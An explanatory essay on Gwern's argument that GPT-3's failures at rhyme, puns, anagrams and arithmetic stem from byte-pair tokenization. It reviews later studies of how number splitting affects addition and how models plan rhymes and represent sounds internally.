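# Gwern on byte-pair encoding: ruling out tokenization before blaming a language model's reasoning

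## What Gwern argued about GPT-3 in 2020

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. For most such models, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into chunks called tokens, often a word or part of a word, and swaps each chunk for a number from a fixed list. The model takes in and produces only these numbers, not letters. This makes no difference for most uses, but it can make a large one on character-level tasks, whose answers depend on the letters or digits inside a token, such as spelling a word or finding a rhyme. If a model gets such a task wrong because the tokens hide information it needs, the error is an encoding failure. An error that remains when the model has the information in usable form is a reasoning failure, which looks the same from outside.

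Gwern Branwen, a writer and researcher who publishes on his own website, argued in 2020 that people were confusing tokenization problems with failures of reasoning in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes it as more than ten times as large as any previous neural network. Users could give it a new task by describing the task or showing a few examples in the prompt, the text they fed it. Gwern got access in June 2020 and collected his results on a page called "GPT-3 Creative Fiction", which was public by 15 July, when the community site MetaFilter linked to it in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). Most of the page consists of poems, parodies and dialogues. His argument about tokens appears in the advice on getting good samples.

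Gwern has kept revising the page since 2020. The remarks on DeepMind's Gopher model must date from the end of 2021 or later, those on GPT-4 from 2023 or later, and one note describes a translation from March 2025. The central claims are about GPT-3 as its first users encountered it.

### How the tokens come about

GPT-3's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as Philip Gage's method for compressing data. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Their version starts with single characters, counts every neighbouring pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. Merges never cross a word boundary. The only setting is the number of merges.

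Take a body of text that consists of the five words "cat cat cat hat that".

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Text afterwards | Tokens in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | c·a·t c·a·t c·a·t h·a·t t·h·a·t | 16 |
| 1 | a + t (5 times) | c·at c·at c·at h·at t·h·at | 11 |
| 2 | c + at (3 times) | cat cat cat h·at t·h·at | 8 |
| 3 | h + at (2 times) | cat cat cat hat t·hat | 6 |

The list now holds seven tokens: c, a, t, h, at, cat and hat. If we number them in that order, the text becomes 6 6 6 7 3 7. All five words rhyme, but you can't tell that from the numbers 6 and 7, and token 5, the rhyming "at", no longer appears in the text.

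GPT-3's list came about in the same way on a much larger scale. It has 50,257 entries: the 256 possible bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text. Strings get a number based on frequency alone, so the entries are a strange mixture. Gwern's examples include the letter "e", the word "nine" and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", which looks like a row of web-page buttons run together.

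OpenAI had a good reason to accept this: BPE fits more text into the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can attend to at once. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens. Gwern estimated that BPE shrinks text to as little as a third of its length in characters, so the window could hold up to three times as much text as it would if each character were a token.

The problem is clearest with numbers. Gwern pointed out that "10" may reach the model as one token, or as "1" followed by "0". The number 70710 has its own token, but many other sequences of tokens also spell it. (Five digits can be split in 16 ways if every piece is in the tokenizer's vocabulary.) *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that a BPE tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order and therefore always splits the same text in the same way, though Gwern's wording could suggest that it chooses at random. The same digits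 may still be split differently inside a longer number. Gwern adds in a note that text the model has just generated can also have different tokens from the same text typed by a user. Both kinds of inconsistency make it harder for a model to learn how digits behave.

### The argument

Gwern's reasoning has four steps.

1. GPT-3 improved on its predecessor GPT-2 less than he expected at rhyme, alliteration, puns, anagrams, acrostics and arithmetic, though it was very good at closely related kinds of writing, such as satire.
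2. Its tokens hide letters and sounds, which the weak tasks depend on and satire does not.
3. Reformatting, which means rewriting the same input so that it falls into different tokens, improves the results on several of the weak tasks.
4. The encoding is therefore a likelier cause than an inability to reason.

The first step rests on Gwern's judgement from reading many samples, and he offers no common scale for comparing progress in satire with progress in rhyme. He also observed, more tellingly, that GPT-3 could explain what a pun was and set up jokes in the right form, but then supplied a word that did not sound right. A model with no grasp of humour would presumably have got the set-up wrong too.

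For the second step, he asks how a model could write a poem in which every word starts with "s" if it receives the letter as one number and "Sally" as three unrelated numbers, for "Sal", "l" and "y". He says the model would have to learn by brute force which tokens go with which, for every possible pair. With fifty thousand tokens, there are about 1.25 billion pairs.

That figure is a worst case. A model that attached a pronunciation to each token would need to learn only about fifty thousand facts, and ordinary text contains clues to them, such as phonetic spellings. Gwern found that GPT-3 could write more English words in the International Phonetic Alphabet than he had expected. So his remark that the encoding erases phonetic knowledge from the training data is too strong, though the encoding does make that knowledge indirect and hard to learn.

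### Trials with spaced letters

The third step matters most because it tests the suspected cause by changing it. Putting spaces between the letters of an anagram gives each letter its own token, which is the same in the scrambled word and the solution. Gwern reported that GPT-3 then seemed to do considerably better. Acrostics, poems whose first letters spell something, worked only when he exposed the relevant letters. Writing numbers with commas similarly improved arithmetic, an effect that another user, Matt Brockman, measured on thousands of examples.

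Gwern ran his own trials with letters informally, by hand in OpenAI's web interface, and reported impressions rather than scores. Spacing out the letters also makes the text about three times as long, by his own figure. Since the model performs a round of computation for every token, some of the gain could come from the extra computation rather than from revealing the letters. BPE tokens also don't permanently prevent models from solving such puzzles. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4, which also uses them, handles scrambled text almost perfectly.

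Melanie Mitchell ran the best documented trial with letters. In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?*, she tested GPT-3 on letter-string puzzles from Copycat, a program she had written as a doctoral student of Douglas Hofstadter. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what ijk changes to. Most people answer ijl, replacing the last letter with its successor, though *At least three good answers* also lists ijd and ijk as common replies. (Gwern's page gives the puzzle as "abc : abcd :: ijk : ijl", but "abcd" must be a slip for "abd", since it would lead to ijkl.) GPT-3 did abysmally at first, and Mitchell said so on Twitter. Several people told her to put spaces between the letters, and when she did, GPT-3 gave the right answers.

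Some onlookers took this as a sign of human-like thought. Mitchell thought that was unjustified and ran a more careful series, with spaces between letters throughout and five trials for each prompt. GPT-3 failed when given no solved example, but answered i j l all five times when given one. It failed to extend the rule to a longer string after one or two examples, but succeeded in all five trials after three. When the letters came in groups, as in i i j j k k, it solved a puzzle of the same length as the example every time. On longer strings of groups, it was right in two of five trials after one example, one of five after two, and none after three. When asked to remove a stray x from the front of a string, it gave the same wrong answer in all five trials.

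Adding spaces between the letters took GPT-3 from complete failure to mixed results. The original failure came from the encoding, so Mitchell's first conclusion from it did not hold. But Gwern concedes that GPT-3 does not solve all letter analogies even with spaces. It still made mistakes on the longer groups, and tokenization is a poor explanation for those because the spaces made each letter visible to the model. Mitchell's own intuition was that robust analogy-making would need something quite different from a statistical language model.

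### Two predictions about rhyme

Gwern predicted that if BPE was the problem, no clever prompt would suddenly make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, and larger models would bring only minor improvements. He allowed that a model could have memorised common rhymes, so the test was whether it could rhyme on words that a user chose.

Users tried hard to get GPT-3 to rhyme, some to prove Gwern wrong, and he counted their failure as support for his argument. He had also tried writing out rhyming pairs in phonetic symbols at the beginnings or ends of lines, putting notes inside the lines, and spacing out the letters. None of these methods produced the kind of large improvement he had seen with anagrams.

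The rhyme part of the case is weaker than it looks, because reformatting is taken to support the tokenization theory both when it works, as with anagrams, and when it fails, as with rhyme. Tokenization could still explain the failure, since adding spaces reveals only spelling, which is an unreliable guide to sound in English, and verse annotated with phonetic symbols must be rare in any training text. Gwern said outright that he had not been able to test GPT-3 on rhyme with a proper encoding. But a model bad at rhyme for some unrelated reason would have behaved the same way in 2020.

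One user noticed that GPT-3 seemed to write Russian one Cyrillic letter at a time, which would mean tokenization did not hide the letters, yet attempts at rhymes and puns gave gibberish. But Russian made up only about 0.18% of the training data, and letter-sized tokens used up the context window quickly. Either could explain the gibberish, so Russian was not a clean test of whether tokenization was to blame.

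The second prediction, about scale, was easier to check because larger models were bound to come. The history of rhyme after GPT-3 shows that it held up less well than the first observations suggested. If the diagnosis was right, engineering could fix the problem. Gwern proposed moving to characters once context windows grew, or varying how the tokenizer splits words during training so that the model learns that the different splits are equivalent. He guessed that leaving 1% or less of the training text in single characters might be enough.

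### What to rule out first

BPE was one part of Gwern's broader rule for diagnosing errors. When GPT-3 got something wrong, he usually found one of four causes: too short a context window, a bad prompt, BPE, or random sampling. He ruled these out before considering explanations such as "language models will never solve X", which are negative capability claims. A capability claim is a statement that a model or a whole class of models can or cannot do something.

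GPT-3's input is limited to 2,048 tokens, so when it writes a longer story, the beginning is eventually missing from its input. If later parts of the story don't follow from the beginning, that isn't evidence of how well the model understands plot.

Prompts made a bigger difference than many testers assumed. On Word in Context, a benchmark in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's paper. According to Gwern, better prompts raised its score above 70%. He also cites a test by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of the technology, who screened questions through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a modified GPT-3. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to the ordinary GPT-3, it answered half of them correctly.

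GPT-3 assigns a probability to each of its fifty thousand tokens, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely token. High temperatures suit fiction, but they can replace the correct answer to a sum with a wrong one. Mitchell used the default of 0.7, which is rather high for puzzles with a preferred answer. That might explain an occasional failed trial, but it is unlikely to explain the same wrong answer five times in a row.

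Gwern summed this up by saying that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. One successful prompt is enough to show that GPT-3 can be prompted to solve a problem, but a tester would have to try every possible prompt to show that it can't. He compared this to an intelligence test, which a child can easily fail on purpose, or out of boredom or dislike of the examiner, but can hardly ace by accident. Arram Sabeti, another early user, wrote much the same in his blog post *GPT-3* (2020), that a failure proves only that your prompt didn't work. He ran four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, five times each, to show how much the quality could vary.

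The maxim needs two qualifications. A success proves something only if the model is unlikely to have guessed or memorized the answer, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Applied strictly, the maxim also makes every negative finding inconclusive, because there is always another prompt to try. Gwern applied it more reasonably, asking critics whether they had tried several strategies, chosen sensible settings and looked at where the answers went wrong. He also looked at the model's probabilities, which give better evidence of absence than sampling does.

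### Parity and word counting

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Gwern gave GPT-3 solved examples, but the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many he added. An answer to the LessWrong question *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task?* reports the same even split. It adds that spacing out the digits to get around BPE did not help, and that GPT-3 mostly just copied the previous line.

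None of the four causes explains this failure, and Gwern did not blame the tokenizer for it. The strings are short, there were plenty of examples, each spaced digit has its own token, and reading the probabilities directly removes sampling noise. If the model had learned even a little of the rule, those probabilities should have shifted.

GPT-3's trouble with parity may come from another part of its design. GPT-3 is a transformer, a network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and parity is hard for such a network because changing any single digit changes the answer. Theorists measure this by average sensitivity, which is the number of positions at which a flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. For parity on strings of length n, it is n, the maximum. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a transformer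 with one layer and one attention head (the component that combines information from different positions) can only compute functions whose average sensitivity grows no faster than the square root of n. Parity exceeds that bound once strings are long enough. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity under fairly realistic conditions. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so their bound does not explain its failure. The difficulty is probably in learning the function. Kozachinskiy and colleagues cite earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, who found that, under certain assumptions, small changes to the parameters of a transformer that computes such a sensitive function easily disrupt its behavior, which makes the right parameters hard to find in training.

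Even this would not have justified saying that language models can never do parity. Gwern separately warned that GPT-3 could solve in one go only what fits into a single pass through its layers, and noted that writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. The LessWrong answer suggests the same for parity, while calling it "somewhat cheating". The single-pass limit is in effect a fifth thing to rule out, and it is unrelated to tokens.

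Gwern also doubted that BPE explained why models miscount words. In his main text, he listed GPT-3's trouble writing stories of exactly six words among the likely effects of BPE, but he partly retracted this in a note. The note discusses GPT-4, so it dates from 2023 or later. He wrote there that trouble counting six letters would be a BPE problem, but trouble counting six words may not be. His doubt is supported by the fact that BPE tokens do not cross the spaces between words, so the model's input keeps the boundaries it needs to count them. He suspected instead that sparsity inside the model was erasing information, which he considered a more fundamental problem than the encoding, since he thought the encoding was easy to fix.

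## Arithmetic and the way numbers are split

Critics soon used GPT-3's arithmetic as evidence of what language models are. In *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences*, Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti (2020) asked it to solve x + 4 = 10, and it correctly answered 6. For x + 40000 = 100000, it answered 50000. They attributed the error to GPT-3's use of statistical patterns and advised people to do sums with a phone app instead. After two more tests, one on meaning and one on ethics, they concluded that GPT-3 was about as intelligent as an old typewriter.

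When Gwern put commas in the same equation, GPT-3 correctly answered 60,000. He saw a similar result with 34,957 + 70,764, a sum from Alan Turing's imaginary conversation with a machine, published in 1950. GPT-3 reliably got it wrong without commas but gave the correct answer, 105,721, with them.

When Gwern added commas, he also lowered the temperature (to 0.15 for Turing's sum) and used a setting that generates 20 answers and keeps the one the model rates most probable. Either of these other changes could turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, John Loeber raised GPT-4's accuracy on a set of additions from 70% to 93.5% just by setting the temperature to zero. But Gwern had one piece of evidence that sampling can't explain. Without commas, GPT-3 assigned low probabilities to the numbers in Turing's sum and to every answer it gave, and with commas those probabilities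 were much higher.

He also offered a rival explanation, that GPT-3 may have learned arithmetic mainly from financial and business writing, which is full of related numbers with commas in them. When he gave it Turing's sum with commas, GPT-3 copied the sum out with dollar signs before answering. On this view, commas help because they make a sum look like text in which sums tend to be correct, and their effect on the tokens may be incidental.

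Gwern reports that commas roughly tripled accuracy in Matt Brockman's larger trial, which used thousands of sums, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck. But Brockman improved accuracy further by adding dollar signs, which don't change how the digits are grouped. The financial explanation fits that further gain better, so the trial does not settle why the formatting helps.

### Irregular tokens

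The tokenization explanation still has good support, because GPT-3's tokenizer splits numbers inconsistently. In *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist examined how it splits the numbers from 0 to 9999. Every one- or two-digit number is a single token. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% are one token and 55% are two, with no obvious pattern. For example, 485 becomes 48·5, but 495 becomes 4·95. Even round numbers differ, since 2500 is one token, 3500 is 35·00 and 4500 is 4·500. A model has to learn which digits each token represents and where the splits fall before it can use columns and carries.

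Commas limit each group to three digits, so only 1,100 different groups can occur. Many of these still take two tokens, but there are few enough that a model could memorize them all.

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, measured the effect of number formats by training a model on each one. They used a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a language model already trained on ordinary text. For each format, they trained the model on 1,000 additions, repeated this with five different sets of examples, and tested it on numbers of up to 30 digits.

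| Format | How 832 looks | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 832 | zero from 5 digits upwards |
| Spaces or underscores | 8 3 2 or 8_3_2 | much higher, but zero by 15 digits |
| Spaces, padded to a fixed length | 0 8 3 2 | about 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, failing from 20 |
| Digits with powers of ten | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

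Ordinary digits did worst, as Gwern's explanation predicts. T5's tokenizer might split 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2, and putting spaces between the digits removes that irregularity. Familiarity is a poor explanation for this result, since few people write numbers with a space after every digit. The model could still learn addition from irregular tokens, as Nogueira and colleagues got every format to at least 97% accuracy with enough training examples.

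### Cutting from the left or from the right

OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits numbers regularly. It has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it cuts longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left. Adding commas makes the groups start from the right instead. In the sum 1234567 + 9876543, for example, the first number is split into 123, 456 and 7 without commas, and into 1, 234 and 567 with them.

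| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 123·456·7 | 1·234·567 |
| Second number | 987·654·3 | 9·876·543 |
| Sum | 111·111·10 | 11·111·110 |

When numbers are split into tokens from the right, the tokens line up by place value. The last pair gives 567 + 543 = 1,110, so the answer's last token is 110 and 1 carries over. The middle pair gives 234 + 876 + 1 = 1,111, so the next token is 111 and 1 carries over again. The first pair gives 1 + 9 + 1 = 11. Each token of the answer depends only on the two tokens in the same position and any carry from the pair to their right.

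When the numbers are split from the left, the first pair of tokens gives 123 + 987 = 1,110, or 1,111 with the carry from the later digits. That is four digits, but the answer's first token holds only three, so the fourth becomes the first digit of the second token. The second token's other two digits come from the 45 in 456 and the 65 in 654. From the second token on, every token of the answer combines parts of two different pairs. This happens because the sum has eight digits and the two numbers have seven. If the sum also had seven, it would be split in the same places as the two numbers.

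In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) ran the controlled test that the early comma trials lacked. They asked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to solve 90 random addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, ten for each combination of lengths. Each prompt began with one, two, four or eight solved examples in the same format. They set the temperature to zero so that random sampling could not affect the comparison.

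After eight examples, GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of the sums when numbers were split into tokens from the left, and 97.8% when commas made the splits run from the right. With one example, the left-to-right score was 68.5%, so more examples helped only a little and came nowhere near closing the gap. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 84.4% with left-to-right splits and 98.9% with right-to-left splits.

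To test whether commas helped because they were familiar, Singh and Strouse replaced them with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, so that 8302080 became 8#302#080 with hash signs. Accuracy barely changed, even though people rarely write numbers that way. This is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-3.5 was responding to the look of financial text. However, grouping by thousands is itself familiar, whatever the separator.

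The commas could also have helped because their extra tokens allowed more computation, as with Gwern's spaced letters. To test this, Singh and Strouse put separators into the left-to-right format as well, which made the prompts equally long, and in another trial added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy. Separators at the left-to-right positions often reduced accuracy further, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" the odd-looking numbers by adding zeros at the end.

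The errors give the best evidence about the cause. In a larger set of 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well with left-to-right cuts as with commas when the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers. On the 400 sums with a longer answer, its accuracy with left-to-right cuts fell to 8.25%. In almost every wrong answer, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong, usually with no pattern in how far off it was. The number of carries made no clear difference, though more carries make a sum harder for people.

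In the worked example, the fourth digit belongs to the sum of the first pair of tokens but doesn't fit in the answer's first token. An accuracy of 8.25% is close to the 10% that guessing this digit would give. Singh and Strouse do not claim to know the mechanism, and misalignment can't fully explain the errors. Two numbers of different lengths are also misaligned when they are split from the left, yet this did little harm when the answer was the same length as the longer number. But the errors are much too regular for a model that answers by loosely matching a sum to similar ones in its training text, and they look like the result of a procedure that goes wrong at a particular step.

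GPT-3.5 could also fix the digit grouping itself. When the solved examples showed it how to copy out the numbers with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when Singh and Strouse supplied the commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. So the model already had access to the digits, but it did not regroup them unless it wrote them out.

Newer versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same gap. The gap was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models are better at overcoming the way their numbers are split, and that Turbo was smaller than GPT-4, but OpenAI had not published the models' sizes.

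These results seriously weaken the inference that Floridi and Chiriatti drew from one wrong answer. They don't directly explain that answer, because GPT-3's number tokens were irregular, while GPT-3.5's were regular but misaligned. Commas reduce both problems, so the early trials could not separate their effects.

### How newer models split numbers

Developers have not settled on one method for splitting numbers. Singh and Strouse list Google's PaLM, Meta's first two Llama models and Mistral's 2023 model as giving every digit its own token, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as using plain BPE for numbers. Meta later switched to grouping up to three digits together in Llama 3.1, according to Dietz and Klakow (2025) in *IGC*.

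OpenAI kept its left-to-right groups of three digits in GPT-5, and they still affect its arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, where splitting from the left and splitting from the right produce the same tokens.

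Many of the wrong answers equaled the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted sideways. The most common shift was three places in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and one place in Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. Bie and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model's tokenizer handles digits.

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. With that permission, Gemini usually wrote a short program to do the addition, but it sometimes failed to use the program or miscopied the result. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the error rates of the newest systems. But they show that long addition without tools remained unreliable in models that could already help with research mathematics. Failure at sums is therefore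 weak evidence about a model's general reasoning, whatever the cause.

### Errors that survive single-digit tokens

Giving each digit its own token does not solve the whole problem. T5's accuracy with spaced digits still fell to zero by 15 digits because the model had no reliable way to tell which digit stood for tens and which for millions. A digit's place value depends on how many digits come after it, and counting them gets harder as the number grows. When Nogueira and colleagues labeled each digit with its power of ten, T5 learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits. Dietz and Klakow cite 2024 work by McLeish and colleagues that also improved arithmetic by adding information about position.

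Gemini and Gemma seem to have the same difficulty. Their numbers shift by one place, which suggests that their tokens hold one digit each. If so, single-digit tokens change how far the numbers shift but don't prevent the shift. Position markers have a limit too. T5 failed on numbers longer than those it had trained on whichever format it used, and versions with up to three billion parameters did no better at learning a general rule.

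Carrying is a separate source of error. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were what Bie and colleagues call close carry errors, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These slips seem to be independent of one another. If the model slips on each such column with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of them. A slip rate of 1% would then make about one sum in six wrong.

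Addition is hard for models partly because they write the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. A model has to work out whether a carry is coming before it has written any of the digits that produce it. This happens with any tokenizer, though how digits are grouped may affect where the errors fall. In Singh and Strouse's tests, 24 of the 25 errors that GPT-3.5 made on numbers with commas were off by one, and all 24 fell on the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token arrives. Singh and Strouse also cite two studies in which models added better when they wrote the answer in reverse.

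Multiplication depends much less on how the digits are grouped. Dietz and Klakow inserted a calculator into an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 without changing the model's own parameters. A small trained component reads the two numbers from the activations after an early layer, ordinary code does the calculation, and another component feeds the result back. The combined system scored 98–99% on a benchmark of arithmetic with numbers of up to five digits, including multiplication. The same model trained with as many extra parameters but no calculator did clearly worse. Since a calculator can't get the right answer from the wrong digits, the activations must have contained the digits in usable form despite the tokenization, so the model's weakness was in multiplying them.

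The structure of the task helps explain why. When two numbers are added, each column involves one pair of digits and a carry. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth column from the right is the sum of four separate products, plus any carry from the earlier columns. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the failure to training. A model trained by a special method to multiply without written steps learned to combine the distant digits correctly, while standard next-token training did not push models towards doing so. Since the digits have to be combined however the tokenizer splits them, single-digit tokens would not remove this obstacle.

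*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of that diagnosis. It argues that the digits are far apart only because we write numbers in a single line. In a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This extends Gwern's point from tokens to the layout of the input. But the grid is an outer product, a table with an entry for every pair of digits, one from each number. Building it does part of the multiplication in advance and leaves the network mostly adding and carrying.

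## Rhymes and puns after GPT-3

For about two years, Gwern's predictions about rhyme held up. DeepMind's Gopher, which used BPE tokens, was larger than GPT-3, at 280 billion parameters, and he judged it considerably better, but it could not write rhyming poetry either. He also cites Wang and colleagues (2021), who trained GPT-2, another BPE model, on more than 2,000 limericks. It still did not produce limericks unless they added a rhyming dictionary, and its rare successes were copies of training examples.

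In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could rhyme for many stanzas in a row. Gwern found its rhymes flawless, and fresher than the stock rhymes of pop lyrics. OpenAI's Jan Leike said on Twitter that he knew of no reason for the change. He denied that the company had added rhyming dictionaries or phonetic transcriptions, or had switched tokenizers. If he was right, ChatGPT had apparently overcome the problem with rhyming while still using the kind of tokenization that was supposed to cause it.

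### Gwern's reply

Gwern concluded that ChatGPT had not learned to rhyme in general. He blamed mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few safe patterns after training on human ratings. In that training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model to score well with the second. Almost any English reader can tell whether a poem rhymes, but free verse is harder to judge, so raters probably favoured rhyme. The second model also worked on BPE tokens, so Gwern thought it could reward only rhymes that the original model had already memorized. ChatGPT would then have learned to stay within that set, and would look fluent until someone asked for a rhyme outside it.

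The sameness of the poems fits this account. ChatGPT kept producing four-line stanzas with regular lines and a vaguely positive ending, even when users told it not to rhyme. Sawicki and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models 17 poems by Walt Whitman, who did not rhyme, and asked for more in his style. Only about a quarter of the results avoided rhymed, regular stanzas. Gwern also gave ChatGPT a simple pun of his own about crossing the road and got six different explanations, all wrong.

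The test in his reply was fair in one respect, because he had already said in 2020 that the user had to supply the words. He also made the checkable claim that ChatGPT would do badly if a tester chose two words and asked it whether they rhymed, or asked it to explain a pun it had not written.

But he then made the condition stricter. Another user reported that ChatGPT had found rhymes for several unusual words, with a few weird mistakes. Gwern objected, correctly, that the model could still choose an answer it had memorized, but the unusual words met his original condition. He also conceded that ChatGPT had memorized more rhymes than he had thought. He published no scores for the tests he proposed, and without them, memorization could explain away almost any number of correct rhymes.

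Mode collapse can also explain why ChatGPT wrote nothing but rhyme, but not how it was able to rhyme. Gwern himself says the ratings could only bring out rhymes that the model already had, so the model underneath ChatGPT, which was newer than the one people tested in 2020, must have contained many. His maxim that sampling cannot prove the absence of knowledge applies here too, so users' failure to get rhymes out of GPT-3 was weaker evidence of a missing ability than he took it to be.

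### Revision and spelling

One early user of GPT-3 suggested a different cause. A language model adds one token at a time, so it cannot revise a line, as a poet would, when the line has led to a word with no good rhyme. He tested GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, and when he filled the prompt with groups of rhyming words, about 40–60% of the next words rhymed. The rest only looked like rhymes, as "dough", "cough" and "rough" do. Giving the model the rhyme words in advance worked for only a handful of lines.

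The tokenization theory doesn't easily explain those near misses. A model that produces words with matching last letters has some access to spelling, even if its tokens hide part of it, but lacks information about sound. This is only a hint, though, because it was one person's impression of a modified GPT-3.

Someone made the same point to Gwern in a later online discussion about tokens. This person argued that rhyme is not a tokenization problem because the information was never in the text, and that you can't tell from the letters of "read" and "bead" that they don't rhyme. (They do rhyme in the present tense, so a reader also needs the rest of the sentence.) Gwern answered that even English spelling follows pronunciation closely, which is why it is so striking when people change how they say a word to match its spelling. The other person agreed that letters carry a lot of information and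 maintained only that they don't carry all of it. That is plainly true, but it doesn't establish how much is missing.

Gwern thought ChatGPT was "almost surely" planning the end of the second line in a rhyming pair in advance, because it rhymed too well to be looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Another commenter suggested that the model already looked ahead just as much before it was trained on ratings, and that this training only made it follow its best plan more firmly. Gwern doubted that anyone could settle this from the outside and proposed it as a problem for interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model.

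### Planning the end of a line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found such plans in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke down the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) into features, patterns that each tend to go with one recognisable idea. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

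The researchers then changed those features to see whether they mattered. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

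This confirms Gwern's guess for at least one model. It also weakens the argument about revision, because a model that can't revise what it has written can still choose a rhyme first and write towards it.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in -ight, and 105 opening lines for each. For a pair of families, they averaged the activations at the end of each family's opening lines and subtracted one average from the other. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations at a single token. After an opening line that ended in "wing", for example, Google's Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In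 all but the weakest models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the ordinary one did without the change.

Changing the rhyme at the end of the first line does not by itself prove planning, since the model might use the altered sound only when it reaches the last word. So Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. All 23 models returned to the original rhyme family more often than chance, which means the middle of the line already favored that rhyme.

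Models trained to follow instructions rhymed better and scored higher on planning than their base versions. This nearly answers Gwern's question, but the base models planned too, so the other commenter may also have been right that later training mainly strengthens an existing tendency. Larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and Maar and colleagues found that differences between tokenizers did not explain this. The words in their rhyme families usually end in the same letters, however, so a model could do well by knowing the spelling alone.

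### Sounds inside the model

A better test of Gwern's diagnosis is whether a model that reads only tokens contains any information about sound. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) examined Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They first looked for this information in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before any processing. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the phonemes, or units of sound, in a single-token word from its embedding. The probe was right for about 96% of words, compared with 42% when trained on random embeddings.

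The probe also gave them a direction for each phoneme. To change a word's vowel, they altered its embedding E as follows:

E′ = E + c(μ − ξ)

Here ξ is the direction for the old vowel, μ is the direction for the new one, and c sets the strength of the change. They chose the short "e" of "bet" as the new vowel, asked the model for rhymes with "leet", and increased c. The model's suggestions moved from words with the "ee" sound to ones with the short "e". So the model was using this vowel information to rhyme, which a probe alone could not have shown.

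McLaughlin and colleagues then looked for the part of the model that carries the sound from the given word to the answer. They ran the model on two words that don't rhyme and swapped the output of one component at a time between the runs. One attention head accounted for 48% of the difference between the two answers, and the next best component for 19%. For "clean", this head promoted a Hindi token pronounced "een", and for "plush" an Arabic one pronounced "sh", which a list of memorized English rhymes would not produce.

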